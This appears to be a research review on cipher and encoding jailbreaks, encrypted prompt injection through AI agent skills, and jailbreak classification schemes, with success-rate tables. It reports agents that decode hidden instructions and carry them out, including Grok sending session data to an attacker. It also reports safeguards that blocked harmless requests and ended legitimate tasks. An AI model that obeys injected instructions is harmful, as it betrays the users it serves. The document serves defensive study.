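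A user who invents a cipher has to explain it to the model, and a classifier that reads the whole conversation gets the same explanation, so the huge number of possible alphabets is less of an obstacle to detection. Simple substitution also preserves the pattern of common and rare letters, which people have used for centuries to break such ciphers without a key. But a fast classifier that uses little compute may be unable to decode the text, which is why there are calls for safeguards as capable as the model.

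### Requiring the model to reason

When a model must reason before it answers, its ability to decode a cipher helps defend it, because its safety training can apply to the plain text in its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 refused a ROT13 request in this way. A monitor with access to the reasoning can check the same plain text. When Zhu and colleagues first gave encoded tasks to their agent, it always decoded the instructions once and then continued in plain text, which they expected an outside monitor to catch.

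The same ability helps an attacker if the model complies. Maximum thinking lowered the jailbreak tax for Opus 4.6, so a model that reasons may refuse more encoded requests but give better answers to those it accepts. The defence therefore depends on how well the model refuses. Rivasseau points out that it also does not help a classifier that reads only the encoded request and reply.

The extra reasoning makes replies slower and more expensive for harmless users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for both models. If reasoning added 1,000 tokens to each reply, a company that sorted a million short messages would pay an extra $40,000, even though few of the messages would be in cipher. A developer could reduce the cost by requiring reasoning only for messages that contain text that looks encoded, but it would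 first have to detect them.

### Screening answers and detecting codes

Screening the output catches a cipher attack in which only the request is encoded, because the classifier can judge a plain English reply like any other text. Attackers therefore often ask for an encoded reply too, which makes the task harder for the model. A classifier that can read common codes forces attackers to use more complex ones, which still carry a substantial jailbreak tax. The classifier and the tax therefore work together, even when neither is enough by itself.

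Safeguards also block harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. To reduce this, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). They still block virology and toxicology work with possible harmful uses.

Safeguards can also interfere with harmless work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. When the safeguards flag a request, an older model can take over. This limits what an attacker gains, but the older model then has to resist the attack. Paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations of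 Fable 5.1 was on such a fallback model.

Rivasseau proposes a different kind of classifier that detects encoded communication whether or not the content is harmful. It wouldn't need to decode anything, so a new alphabet would be no harder to detect than an old one. But it would also flag harmless messages, and most encoded text is harmless, such as Base64 that programmers paste from log files, students' cryptography exercises, and puzzles.

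Suppose, to use invented numbers, that out of a million conversations, 5,000 contain encoded text for ordinary reasons and five are cipher attacks. Even a perfect detector of encoded text would flag 5,005 conversations, and only one in 1,001 of those would be an attack. Rivasseau therefore suggests that a flag should have mild consequences and shouldn't get anyone banned. A developer could ask the user for plain text or send the conversation to a slower, more capable classifier. Refusing all encoded text would be simpler, but it would block the harmless requests too.

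### What recent system cards report

Developers publish some of their own jailbreak results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and these results mostly show improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only refusals by the model itself. OpenAI also uses classifiers and later reviews of conversations, so some answers to the other 8.5% of requests might not reach a user. OpenAI also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests.

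OpenAI followed this in October with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. 鲍's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, summarised their system card. Both models resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many attempts the attacker had. In tests of the instruction hierarchy, which are more relevant to claims of authority than to ciphers, they scored 99.99% and 99.79%.

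SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model. The one with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

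Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. However, Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its answers. The classifiers still blocked some harmless uses, but fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are also one model with two sets of safeguards, so the strength of the classifiers still matters a great deal.

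None of these results measures ciphers separately. Even a very high figure can refer to a single attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new Fable 5 classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the one technique that had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. The most direct evidence on ciphers is still Franco's test of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in which fixed ciphers almost never worked. Those ciphers were ready-made, though, while Rivasseau's alphabets can be new for every conversation.

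## Encrypted instructions given to AI agents

In the cipher attacks described so far, the attacker types the encoded request and receives the answer. An encoded instruction can also come from a third party, inside a file or web page that an innocent user asks an AI agent to work with. If the agent decodes the instruction and carries it out, the attack is a prompt injection by cipher. In October 2026, *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested such attacks on eight models. Agents leave a record of their commands and files, so the researchers could check separately whether a model decoded the text and whether it then obeyed, which most cipher studies struggle to do.

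### Skills as a route to the agent

The study hid its instructions in agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that teaches an agent a task such as editing presentations. The agent's system prompt lists each skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full instructions only when a task seems to require them (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026, *Skill-Inject*). Most skills come from outside developers through online marketplaces, and users rarely read them closely.

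Criminals already exploit this. *Technical Report* (2026) dates the first documented campaign to February 2026 and counts more than 30 malicious skills in it. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes attackers who first put Base64-encoded payloads in skill files, then switched to the simpler method of using skills only to lure users to a fake website that hosts the malware. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills.

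Unlike in a jailbreak, the cipher here mainly hides the instruction from the people and programs that check a skill before anyone installs it. A safety-trained model may not refuse the instruction even in plain text. Backing up a file to a server, for instance, is an ordinary task that becomes theft only if the server belongs to an attacker.

The instruction hierarchy is also a poor fit for skills. It works best when a model can treat outside material as data and ignore any commands in it, but a skill consists of commands the user wants the agent to follow. Schmotz and colleagues therefore describe the problem as distinguishing bad instructions from good ones.

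Encoded instructions can also reach an agent by routes other than skills. As Chen and colleagues note, researchers showed in 2023 that Bing Chat could decode and follow a Base64 instruction from outside the conversation. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI put an encrypted instruction on a web page. When a user asked xAI's Grok to examine the page, Grok decrypted the instruction with its own code tool and sent private session data to the attacker without asking the user. Adversa AI believes the decrypted text gained credibility because it came from the model's own tool. The company reported the attack to xAI in June 2026, had received no reply by August and found that the attack still worked.

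### One instruction, four stages

Chen and colleagues took 139 test cases from the benchmark that Schmotz and colleagues built. Each case pairs a hidden instruction with an ordinary task. In one, the user asks for a closing slide in a financial presentation, and the hidden instruction is to back up the file by running a script.

In the first version of the attack, the researchers encoded the instruction with a Caesar cipher. With a key of three, "make a backup" becomes "pdnh d edfnxs". The altered skill also included a suggestion to decode the line, and the agent had a second skill that explained the cipher.

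In the second version, the researchers encrypted the instruction with AES, a modern encryption standard, and used the Caesar cipher to encode a note on how to decrypt it. The agent had a script for AES decryption. It had to act on decoded text twice, first by running the script and then by carrying out the decrypted instruction. Because the agent received everything it needed for decryption, AES only kept the instruction out of plain sight.

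The table shows the backup instruction at each of the four stages. The percentages are shares of all 139 cases. The results for GPT-6 Sol are with two layers, and those for Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, are with the Caesar cipher alone.

| Stage | Measure | What counts in the backup case | GPT-6 Sol, two layers | Muse-Glimmer-30B, Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Decryption attempt rate | The agent tries to decode the text | 97.8% | 91.4% |
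| Decoding | Decryption success rate | It recovers the complete instruction | 94.2% | 84.2% |
| Attempting | Attack attempt rate | It then tries to run the backup script, even if the command fails | 39.6% | 64.0% |
| Completing | Attack success rate | A log file shows that the script ran | 29.5% | 47.5% |

Merely reading the encoded line doesn't count as noticing. With two layers, decoding only the Caesar note doesn't count as recovering the instruction.

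GPT-6 Sol decoded 131 of the 139 encrypted instructions, tried to carry out 55 and succeeded with 41. Most of the drop came between decoding an instruction and attempting it. Fourteen attempts failed, for example because a command didn't work.

A fifth measure, the task completion rate, is the share of cases in which the user got what they asked for, excluding 39 cases with destructive tasks. The attack hardly changed this rate on the four open-weight models. Muse-Glimmer-30B completed 76% of tasks with clean skills and 72% with the Caesar attack, and Qwen3.8 27B completed 64% in both conditions. A user who checked only the finished slide would probably not notice the attack.

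GPT-6 Luna, one of the eight models tested, judged all five measures, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels. But the judge had to look for specific things, such as a command in the log or a new file, which is easier than rating how harmful an answer is.

### Results for all eight models

As with CipherChat, the attack success rate is the share of instructions decoded multiplied by the success rate after decoding. The formula is exact here because Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent recovered the complete instruction. For GPT-6 Sol with two layers, the success rate after decoding is 41/131, or 31.3%. The table gives all three figures for both versions.

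| Model | Caesar: recovered | Caesar: succeeded | Caesar: succeeded after recovery | Two layers: recovered | Two layers: succeeded | Two layers: succeeded after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2% | 31.7% | 59.5% | 71.2% | 40.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.8% | 20.9% | 44.6% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 27.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 47.5% | 56.4% | 93.5% | 36.0% | 38.5% |
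| Qwen3.8 27B | 78.4% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 61.9% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% | 11.5% | 44.4% | 94.2% | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 20.1% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The highest recovery rate (94.2%, for GPT-6 Sol) and the highest success rate (47.5%, for Muse-Glimmer-30B) come from different versions of the attack. In the two-layer version, the two models decoded the instructions almost equally often, but the attack succeeded somewhat more often on Muse-Glimmer-30B.

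The models differed widely in how often they acted on the instructions they decoded. With the Caesar cipher, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 decoded similar shares of the instructions, but the attack succeeded 2 times on Haiku and 28 times on Sonnet. Qwen3.8 27B decoded more instructions than either but rarely acted on them.

### What the second layer changed

The second layer raised the success rate for three models and lowered it for five. Successes rose from 16 to 41 for GPT-6 Sol and from 44 to 56 for Gemma 4 31B. They fell from 66 to 50 for Muse-Glimmer-30B, from 29 to 10 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B and from 28 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other three models changed by only two successes each, with GPT-6 Luna going from 7 to 9, Qwen3.8 27B from 8 to 6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from 2 to 0.

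All three models that succeeded more often with the layered version than with the Caesar version recovered more instructions but carried out a smaller share of them. For GPT-6 Sol, the number recovered rose from 36 to 131, which far outweighed the fall in the share carried out from 44.4% to 31.3%. It recovered more mainly because it tried to decode the text in 97.8% of the layered cases, compared with 33.1% of the Caesar ones. Chen and colleagues don't establish why it tried more often, but the layered version also added a skill and a script, which may have made decryption look like a normal part of the job.

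Muse-Glimmer-30B also recovered more instructions with two layers, but the share it carried out fell by enough to outweigh this gain. The other four models recovered fewer. Part of Qwen3.8 27B's decline comes from how the researchers counted. In some runs it decoded the Caesar note, identified it as a prompt injection and stopped. This counts as a failure to decrypt in the layered version, but in the Caesar version it would count as a successful decryption followed by a refusal to act.

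Six of the seven models for which the comparison is possible were less likely to carry out an instruction after decoding it from two layers of encryption. An instruction encrypted twice may look more suspicious, but the two percentages for each model cover different sets of cases. The 36 Caesar instructions that GPT-6 Sol decoded may have been the ones it was most likely to follow anyway.

Earlier attempts at layering ciphers made decoding harder. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), attack success fell once a prompt combined four or more ciphers, and with six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered only about half of the requests. In Chen and colleagues' study, a script does the difficult decoding, so a layer of strong encryption adds little work for the agent. The attack also worked on the four open-weight models when either of two other modern encryption methods replaced AES, and none of the three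 methods was consistently the most effective.

### Are better decoders less safe?

Handa and colleagues argued in 2024 that larger models are more vulnerable to complex ciphers because they can decode them. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) suggested that models could become less safe as they got better at understanding encoded requests. The new results support only part of this view. An agent must decode an instruction before it can follow it, but once they had done so, the models in the Caesar version completed the attack between 2.6% and 59.5% of the time.

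The rank correlation between recovery and attack success, calculated from the table, is 0.33 for the Caesar version and 0.76 for the layered one. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks that better decoders are less safe, because it comes from only eight models. Some positive correlation is also built into the measures, since an attack can't succeed without recovery.

The recovery rate is also a poor measure of a model's ability to decode ciphers. GPT-6 Sol recovered only about a quarter of the instructions in the Caesar version, yet it nearly always decoded the layered version, which begins with a Caesar cipher. It could evidently decode the Caesar version too, but often did not try to.

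Decoding helped Qwen3.8 27B resist the injection, as it had helped o1 with ROT13, because the model could identify the injection only after reading the Caesar-cipher note. Muse-Glimmer-30B was vulnerable because it so often treated the decoded text as instructions to follow.

### What the encryption adds

Chen and colleagues didn't run the same instructions in plain text, so their study can't show whether encryption makes an agent more or less likely to obey. Schmotz and colleagues had tested plain-text instructions of the same kind on earlier models, and success rates ranged from 41.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. With Chen and colleagues' encrypted instructions, success rates were below 41% in both versions for seven of the eight models. This suggests that encryption lowers the attacker's success rate, but the two studies used different models and skill files.

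An attacker may also have better options than encryption. In the plain-text study, putting the malicious action in a script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for instructions that could be legitimate in some settings, often because the model ran the script without checking it.

The length of the skills is another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to shorten the benchmark's skill files before adding the hidden text. With the original files, the layered attack's success rate fell from 40.3% to 1.4% on Gemma 4 31B and from 36.0% to 8.6% on Muse-Glimmer-30B. Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoded lines stand out less in a long file, though the rewriting also changed the wording and organisation. The main results may therefore greatly overstate the danger of a line hidden in a typical long skill. They apply better to an attacker who publishes a short skill.

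The separate skill that explains the Caesar cipher helped but was not required. With only a hint that the line was encoded, the success rate barely changed on Muse-Glimmer-30B, at 46.0%, but fell from 31.7% to 13.7% on Gemma 4 31B. The layered attack still needed the decryption script.

### Scanners, refusals and permissions

Chen and colleagues ran the altered skills through two scanners. Cisco's Skill Scanner marked 6 of the 139 Caesar skills and 4 of the 139 layered ones as unsafe, and SkillRisk marked none. The warnings may have concerned something other than the hidden text. The researchers used only Cisco's basic analysers, which look for known patterns, and left out its optional review by a language model, which might decode a Caesar cipher easily. Cisco warns that a scan with no findings doesn't mean there is no risk.

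Anthropic's service sometimes stopped an agent partway with a refusal error. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 this happened in 41 of the 139 Caesar cases and 40 of the layered ones, so these errors don't explain why the attack succeeded much less often with two layers. With Claude Haiku 5.5 it happened in 17 Caesar cases and 4 layered ones. The errors also ended the user's legitimate task. Under attack, the Claude models completed between 42% and 55% of users' tasks, compared with 78% to 85% for the two GPT-6 models, although refusals may account for only part of the gap.

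Other defences examine the agent's actions, which encryption doesn't disguise. An agent that uploads a file must make the same network request whether it read the instruction in plain English or decrypted it first. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran skills in an isolated environment and watched their effects. This caught 97% of attacks in one benchmark, with a 2% false positive rate, and 87% of real malicious skills. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving each skill only the permissions it needs and requiring authorization for actions with outside effects. If software outside the model enforces these limits, it can block a slide-editing skill from uploading files even when the agent decodes an instruction to do so. But a skill that backs up files needs permission to upload them, so the software would also have to check where the files are going.

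## How classification schemes place the two kinds of attack

Researchers have sorted jailbreaks in dozens of ways, and they often disagree about where claims of authority belong. One of the more detailed schemes comes from Sapienza University of Rome. In October 2025, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, combined earlier schemes with observations from attacks by their own students. They sorted the techniques into seven families by how each gets past a model's safeguards:

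- **Impersonation and fictional scenarios.** The model plays a character, or the request is part of a story, a game or a supposed research project.
- **Privilege escalation.** The prompt simulates special rights or a mode without restrictions.
- **Persuasion.** The user argues with the model, flatters it or puts pressure on it.
- **Cognitive overload.** The request comes with distractions, puzzles or a great deal of other text.
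- **Encoding and obfuscation.** The request is in an unusual form that filters may not recognise.
- **Goal conflict.** The prompt gives the model an aim that clashes with refusing, such as starting its answer with a set phrase.
- **Data poisoning.** Earlier parts of the conversation contain false claims or examples of bad answers. (The term usually means tampering with training data.)

The privilege-escalation family has three techniques. In administrator mode, the attacker claims that the model is running in a developer mode or something similar. In the simulated jailbroken model technique, the attacker tells the model that it is already free of its rules. Typographical authority uses capitals or other visual cues to make a request look like an order. Capitals are an odd fit for this family because they don't claim any special rights.

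Giarrusso and colleagues equate this family with Liu and colleagues' privilege-escalation type from 2023. But ten of Liu and colleagues' 14 privilege-escalation prompts used the "superior model" pattern, and the Sapienza scheme has no such technique under privilege escalation. The scheme's nearest equivalent is a kind of role play.

Besides ciphers, the encoding family includes Base64, rare languages, lookalike letters, misspellings, paraphrases, trigger phrases and requests placed inside computer code or JSON.

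### Authority as privilege and as persuasion

A prompt that cites a respected expert or institution also relies on authority, but Giarrusso and colleagues count it as persuasion. Suppose a publisher's chatbot is told not to reveal how a novel ends. One user tries to persuade it to make an exception by saying that literary scholars approve of spoilers. Another claims that the rule no longer applies because the chatbot is in an editor's mode, in which endings aren't secret.

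Under an instruction hierarchy, the chatbot should follow the publisher's rule in both cases. The difference matters for defence when no written rule applies and the chatbot has to judge for itself whether a request is harmful. It should then consider a good reason for asking but ignore an invented mode.

A user's claim to be the model's developer falls between privilege escalation and persuasion. Giarrusso and colleagues mention "claiming administrative roles" in their general description of privilege escalation, but none of their three techniques covers a claim about the user. The claim could also work as persuasion by making a request seem more legitimate. Abbas and Xu's users claimed an identity without first declaring the rules void, so their conversations are arguably closer to persuasion.

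Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *PIAtlas*, draw the lines differently. Their scheme covers prompt injections, but many of the techniques are the same as in jailbreaks. They separate three ways of invoking authority:

- A claim in ordinary prose about who the speaker is counts as social engineering, whether the speaker claims to be an expert, a manager or a developer.
- Text formatted to look as if it comes from a trusted source, such as a fake system message, counts as structural spoofing.
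- A claim that the model is in a different mode counts as scenario framing, along with role play and fiction.

They also match each group to a different defence. For authority claimed in prose, they suggest checking the claim outside the prompt; for fake formatting, separating trusted from untrusted text more clearly; and for false modes, training the model to behave the same way in any scenario. This is a practical advantage over a single privilege-escalation family, which would put a fake system message and a false developer mode together.

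Other researchers use the same words for different things. *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests safety classifiers, lists a technique called "Authority & Obedience" under psychological hacking, next to role play. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses "privilege escalation" to mean a type of cyberattack that a harmful prompt asks for help with. A plain request for help getting administrator rights on someone else's computer would therefore count as privilege escalation, but a developer-mode prompt about phishing would count as phishing.

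### What 48 students achieved

Giarrusso and colleagues collected attacks from 48 students on a master's course. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English text. Most wrote in Italian. The nine tasks included getting the model to give dangerous information, express ethnic bias, make things up or reveal a secret word from its system prompt. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations. The researchers then labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand.

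The table shows results for the three most relevant families and for plain requests. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from the counts.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 11% to 19% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 6% to 19% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | 6% to 15% |
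| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 3% to 13% |

Privilege escalation seems to have worked almost twice as often as no technique, but the difference could easily be chance. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ conversations, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The difference between privilege escalation and no technique is 4.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.9. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about −3 to +12 points. It runs from −4 to +10 for encoding and no technique, and from −6 to +9 for privilege escalation and encoding. All three intervals include zero, so the data don't show that either kind of attack worked better than a plain request, or that one worked better than the other. The researchers would have needed nearly 600 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a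 real difference between 11.0% and 6.4%.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the conversations were independent, but the same 48 people wrote all of them, and some are branches that share a beginning. The evidence is better for all techniques taken together. Conversations that used at least one technique succeeded 14.2% of the time (178 of 1,254), compared with 6.4%, and a difference that large is less likely to be chance.

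The labels also overlap, since the totals for the seven families add up to 2,296 but there were only 1,364 conversations. A success counted under privilege escalation may also have involved role play or a forced opening, so the family's success rate doesn't show which technique mattered. Liu and colleagues' study had the same problem.

The tasks also varied in difficulty. Students succeeded 48% of the time when they only had to break an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt, so any technique they used often on that task would look more effective. Getting the model to break such a restriction or reveal the secret word defeats only a developer's instruction, not safety training.

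The encoding family's rate is hard to interpret for ciphers because the family includes so many other techniques. A small model may also fail to read an encoded request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64.

### Giving the scheme to GPT-5

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their scheme could help a model detect jailbreaks. They used the 91 successful conversations that did not involve attacks on the system prompt. They showed GPT-5 only the user's side of each conversation and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign", once without the scheme and once with it.

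| | Detected with the scheme | Missed with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without the scheme** | 58 | 2 |
| **Missed without the scheme** | 13 | 18 |

GPT-5 detected 60 of the 91 attempts (65.9%) without the scheme and 71 (78.0%) with it. The result changed for 15 conversations and improved in 13 of them. If the scheme made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the scheme probably did improve detection in these conversations.

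Every conversation in the test was an attack, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The long list of jailbreak techniques may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, rather than better at telling jailbreaks from ordinary ones. To check, the researchers would have had to include harmless conversations and count the false alarms. They had also refined the scheme using attacks from the same student challenge, which could make it fit these conversations unusually well. The largest gain, 29.4 percentage points, was on attempts to make the model state falsehoods, which are quite different from requests for dangerous help.

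GPT-5 was much worse at identifying the techniques. In a second test, it saw the whole conversation except the model's last reply and had to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. For the seven families, average recall (the share of the human labels that GPT-5 also gave) was 0.22 without the scheme and 0.26 with it. For the more specific techniques at the next level, it rose from 0.14 to 0.20.

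These scores are low. The 185 successful conversations have 311 labels across the seven families, and 105 of those are for impersonation, so answering "impersonation" every time would match about a third of the labels. The comparison is rough, because the test used only 91 of these conversations and may have averaged recall differently, but it suggests that GPT-5 rarely identified the same techniques as the human annotators. Inconsistent labelling may also explain part of the result. The study reports no check on whether two people would give the same labels, and if they often wouldn't, no detector could score well.

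### What other schemes sort on

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 published schemes, which have 1,488 categories in total. They found that 779 describe how an attacker constructs the text. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Many schemes mix several of these kinds of category, which is one reason they are hard to reconcile.

How an attack is classified depends on what the scheme sorts by. Liu and colleagues sorted prompts by the story the attacker tells the model, such as that the model is a character or is in sudo mode. Wei and colleagues sorted attacks by the failure of safety training they exploit.

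*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks into six categories by how the attacker produces the prompt. "Human-based" attacks use jailbreak prompts that people have shared online, and "obfuscation-based" attacks disguise the request, for example by encoding or translating it. In three other categories, a program produces the prompt by varying existing jailbreaks, using feedback from earlier attempts or training a model to write attacks. In the sixth, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and adjusts the settings that control how the model picks its words.

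Rao and colleagues borrowed their categories of technique from linguistics. A technique can work at the level of characters (orthographic), words (lexical), grammar (morpho-syntactic), meaning (semantic) or context of use (pragmatic). They classified the attacker's intent separately, because attackers can use one technique for many purposes or many techniques for one purpose.

The table places five attacks in these four schemes and the Sapienza scheme. An asterisk marks a placement that the researchers made themselves. The other placements follow from the researchers' definitions, and some are debatable.

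| Attack | Giarrusso and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Chu and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mode | Privilege escalation* | Privilege escalation* | Competing objectives | Human-based* | Pragmatic |
| Claim to be the developer | Privilege escalation or persuasion | Privilege escalation, but none of its patterns | Competing objectives | Human-based, if copied from the web | Pragmatic |
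| Base64 | Encoding and obfuscation* | No clear place | Mismatched generalization* | Obfuscation-based* | Orthographic |
| Invented cipher | Encoding and obfuscation | No clear place | Mismatched generalization | Obfuscation-based | Orthographic, or lexical if it swaps whole words |
| Policy Puppetry | Four families | Pretending and privilege escalation | Both failures | Human-based or obfuscation-based | Orthographic and pragmatic |

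Ciphers are easy to place except in Liu and colleagues' scheme, where the closest pattern is translation. Claims of authority are harder to place because only two of the five schemes have a category for them. The other three group them with role play or with other prompts that people post online.

Policy Puppetry doesn't fit in one category of any scheme. In the Sapienza scheme, the leetspeak and mock file format belong to encoding and obfuscation, the fictional scene to impersonation, the settings that forbid refusals to goal conflict, and the official appearance to privilege escalation. Chu and colleagues' scheme appears to allow a single category, but which one depends on whether one classifies the published template or the disguised request inside it.

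Researchers classify even "Do Anything Now", a famous and much simpler prompt, in different ways. Liu and colleagues count it as pretending, *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* (2024) puts it under privilege escalation, and Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as fiction combined with goal conflict. The choice affects the success rate calculated for each family. "Do Anything Now" succeeded in 7 of the 22 student conversations that used it. If none of those 22 already had the privilege-escalation label, moving them into that family would raise the family's success rate from 11.0% to 14.8%.

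### What each scheme is good for

Liu and colleagues' scheme is useful for describing what people write. Someone who collects prompts from forums can apply most of it by reading them, and can see when a new story becomes popular. The scheme does little to explain why a story works, and two prompts that tell the same story can perform very differently. When Chu and colleagues tested two popular developer-mode prompts on GPT-4, one succeeded 8% of the time and the other 51%.

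Wei and colleagues' scheme, which sorts attacks by the failure they exploit, is more useful for deciding what to fix. If an attack exploits mismatched generalization, a developer can extend safety training to the unusual input or use a classifier that decodes it. If it exploits competing objectives, covering more kinds of input won't remove the conflict, and the developer has to change which objective takes priority. But nobody can tell for certain from the prompt alone which failure is involved, because that depends on how the model was trained. The scheme also doesn't distinguish a false claim to be an administrator from a prompt that uses a fictional villain, because both create competing objectives.

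Chu and colleagues' categories partly predict which defences work. The team tested the attacks on nine models with 160 requests and then added defences, including Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreaks, and a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine models.

| Attack | Category | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | Perplexity filter | All eight defences |
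|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mode, version 2 | Human-based | 43% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Base64 | Obfuscation-based | 16% | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| Base64 with a forced opening and style rules | Obfuscation-based | 28% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| Translation into Zulu | Obfuscation-based | 30% | 29% | 4% | 4% |
| DrAttack (harmless-looking synonyms) | Obfuscation-based | 63% | 57% | 63% | 36% |

Prompt-Guard stopped the developer-mode prompt completely but did nothing against Base64. Chu and colleagues explain that shared prompts, and the automatic attacks that start from them, are easy to recognise because they resemble one another. If so, a prompt's origin would matter more to detection than its claim of authority. A newly written claim might get past the same classifier, although the study didn't test one.

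Defences work less consistently against the obfuscation-based attacks. The perplexity filter stopped most of the Zulu requests but none of the Base64 ones, and DrAttack often got past all eight defences combined. Someone choosing a defence therefore needs to know more than that the attack disguises the request.

The success rates are less informative. Plain requests succeeded 42% of the time, so developer mode added almost nothing on average, and Base64 did worse than no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues later criticised these 160 requests. The models are also old, with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 among the strongest.

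Rao and colleagues' linguistic levels suggest which defences might work against each attack. A filter can undo an orthographic disguise by decoding the text before judging it, but decoding won't expose a false claim about the user. Damianakis and Psounis likewise tell annotators to decode any hidden text before looking for other techniques. Keeping intent separate also lets a researcher compare the same harmful request in plain text, in Base64 and in developer mode.

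Classifying attacks can also show what tests leave out. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,663 attack templates from existing prompt-injection collections with 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the existing templates and 69% of the competition ones, so tests based on the existing collections would have included few ciphers. The shares were 35% and 76% for fake formatting, and 29% and 67% for social engineering. The competition figures come from a single event in which most entries failed, so they show what attackers tried rather than which techniques worked.

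Shvets (2026) did a similar audit with a grid of four kinds of target and six kinds of technique, based on 932 studies. Three major benchmarks covered parts of the grid that did not overlap, and together they covered at most a quarter of it.

### One label or several

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, requires exactly one label per attack. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that a benchmark needs this rule. If two people can label the same prompt differently, the success rate for each category depends on who labelled the prompts. An apparent improvement from one year to the next might then come from a change in labels.

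Each attack goes in the category of its dominant mechanism, so Maple and colleagues leave out prompts in which no single mechanism clearly dominates. These could well include Policy Puppetry and the combination that succeeded on 94% of requests in the *Jailbroken* experiment. A benchmark like this can measure simple attacks consistently but miss some of the strongest ones.

The consortium applied the rule in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests and reported results for 11 attacks. Role play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding, direct attempts to override the rules and small changes of wording were all between 12.0% and 14.9%, compared with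 11.1% for plain requests.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that putting a request in a false frame works better than disguising its wording. The 11 attacks are spread over seven reported categories, so most categories' results come from only one or two attacks. The benchmark's designers also point out that some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests.

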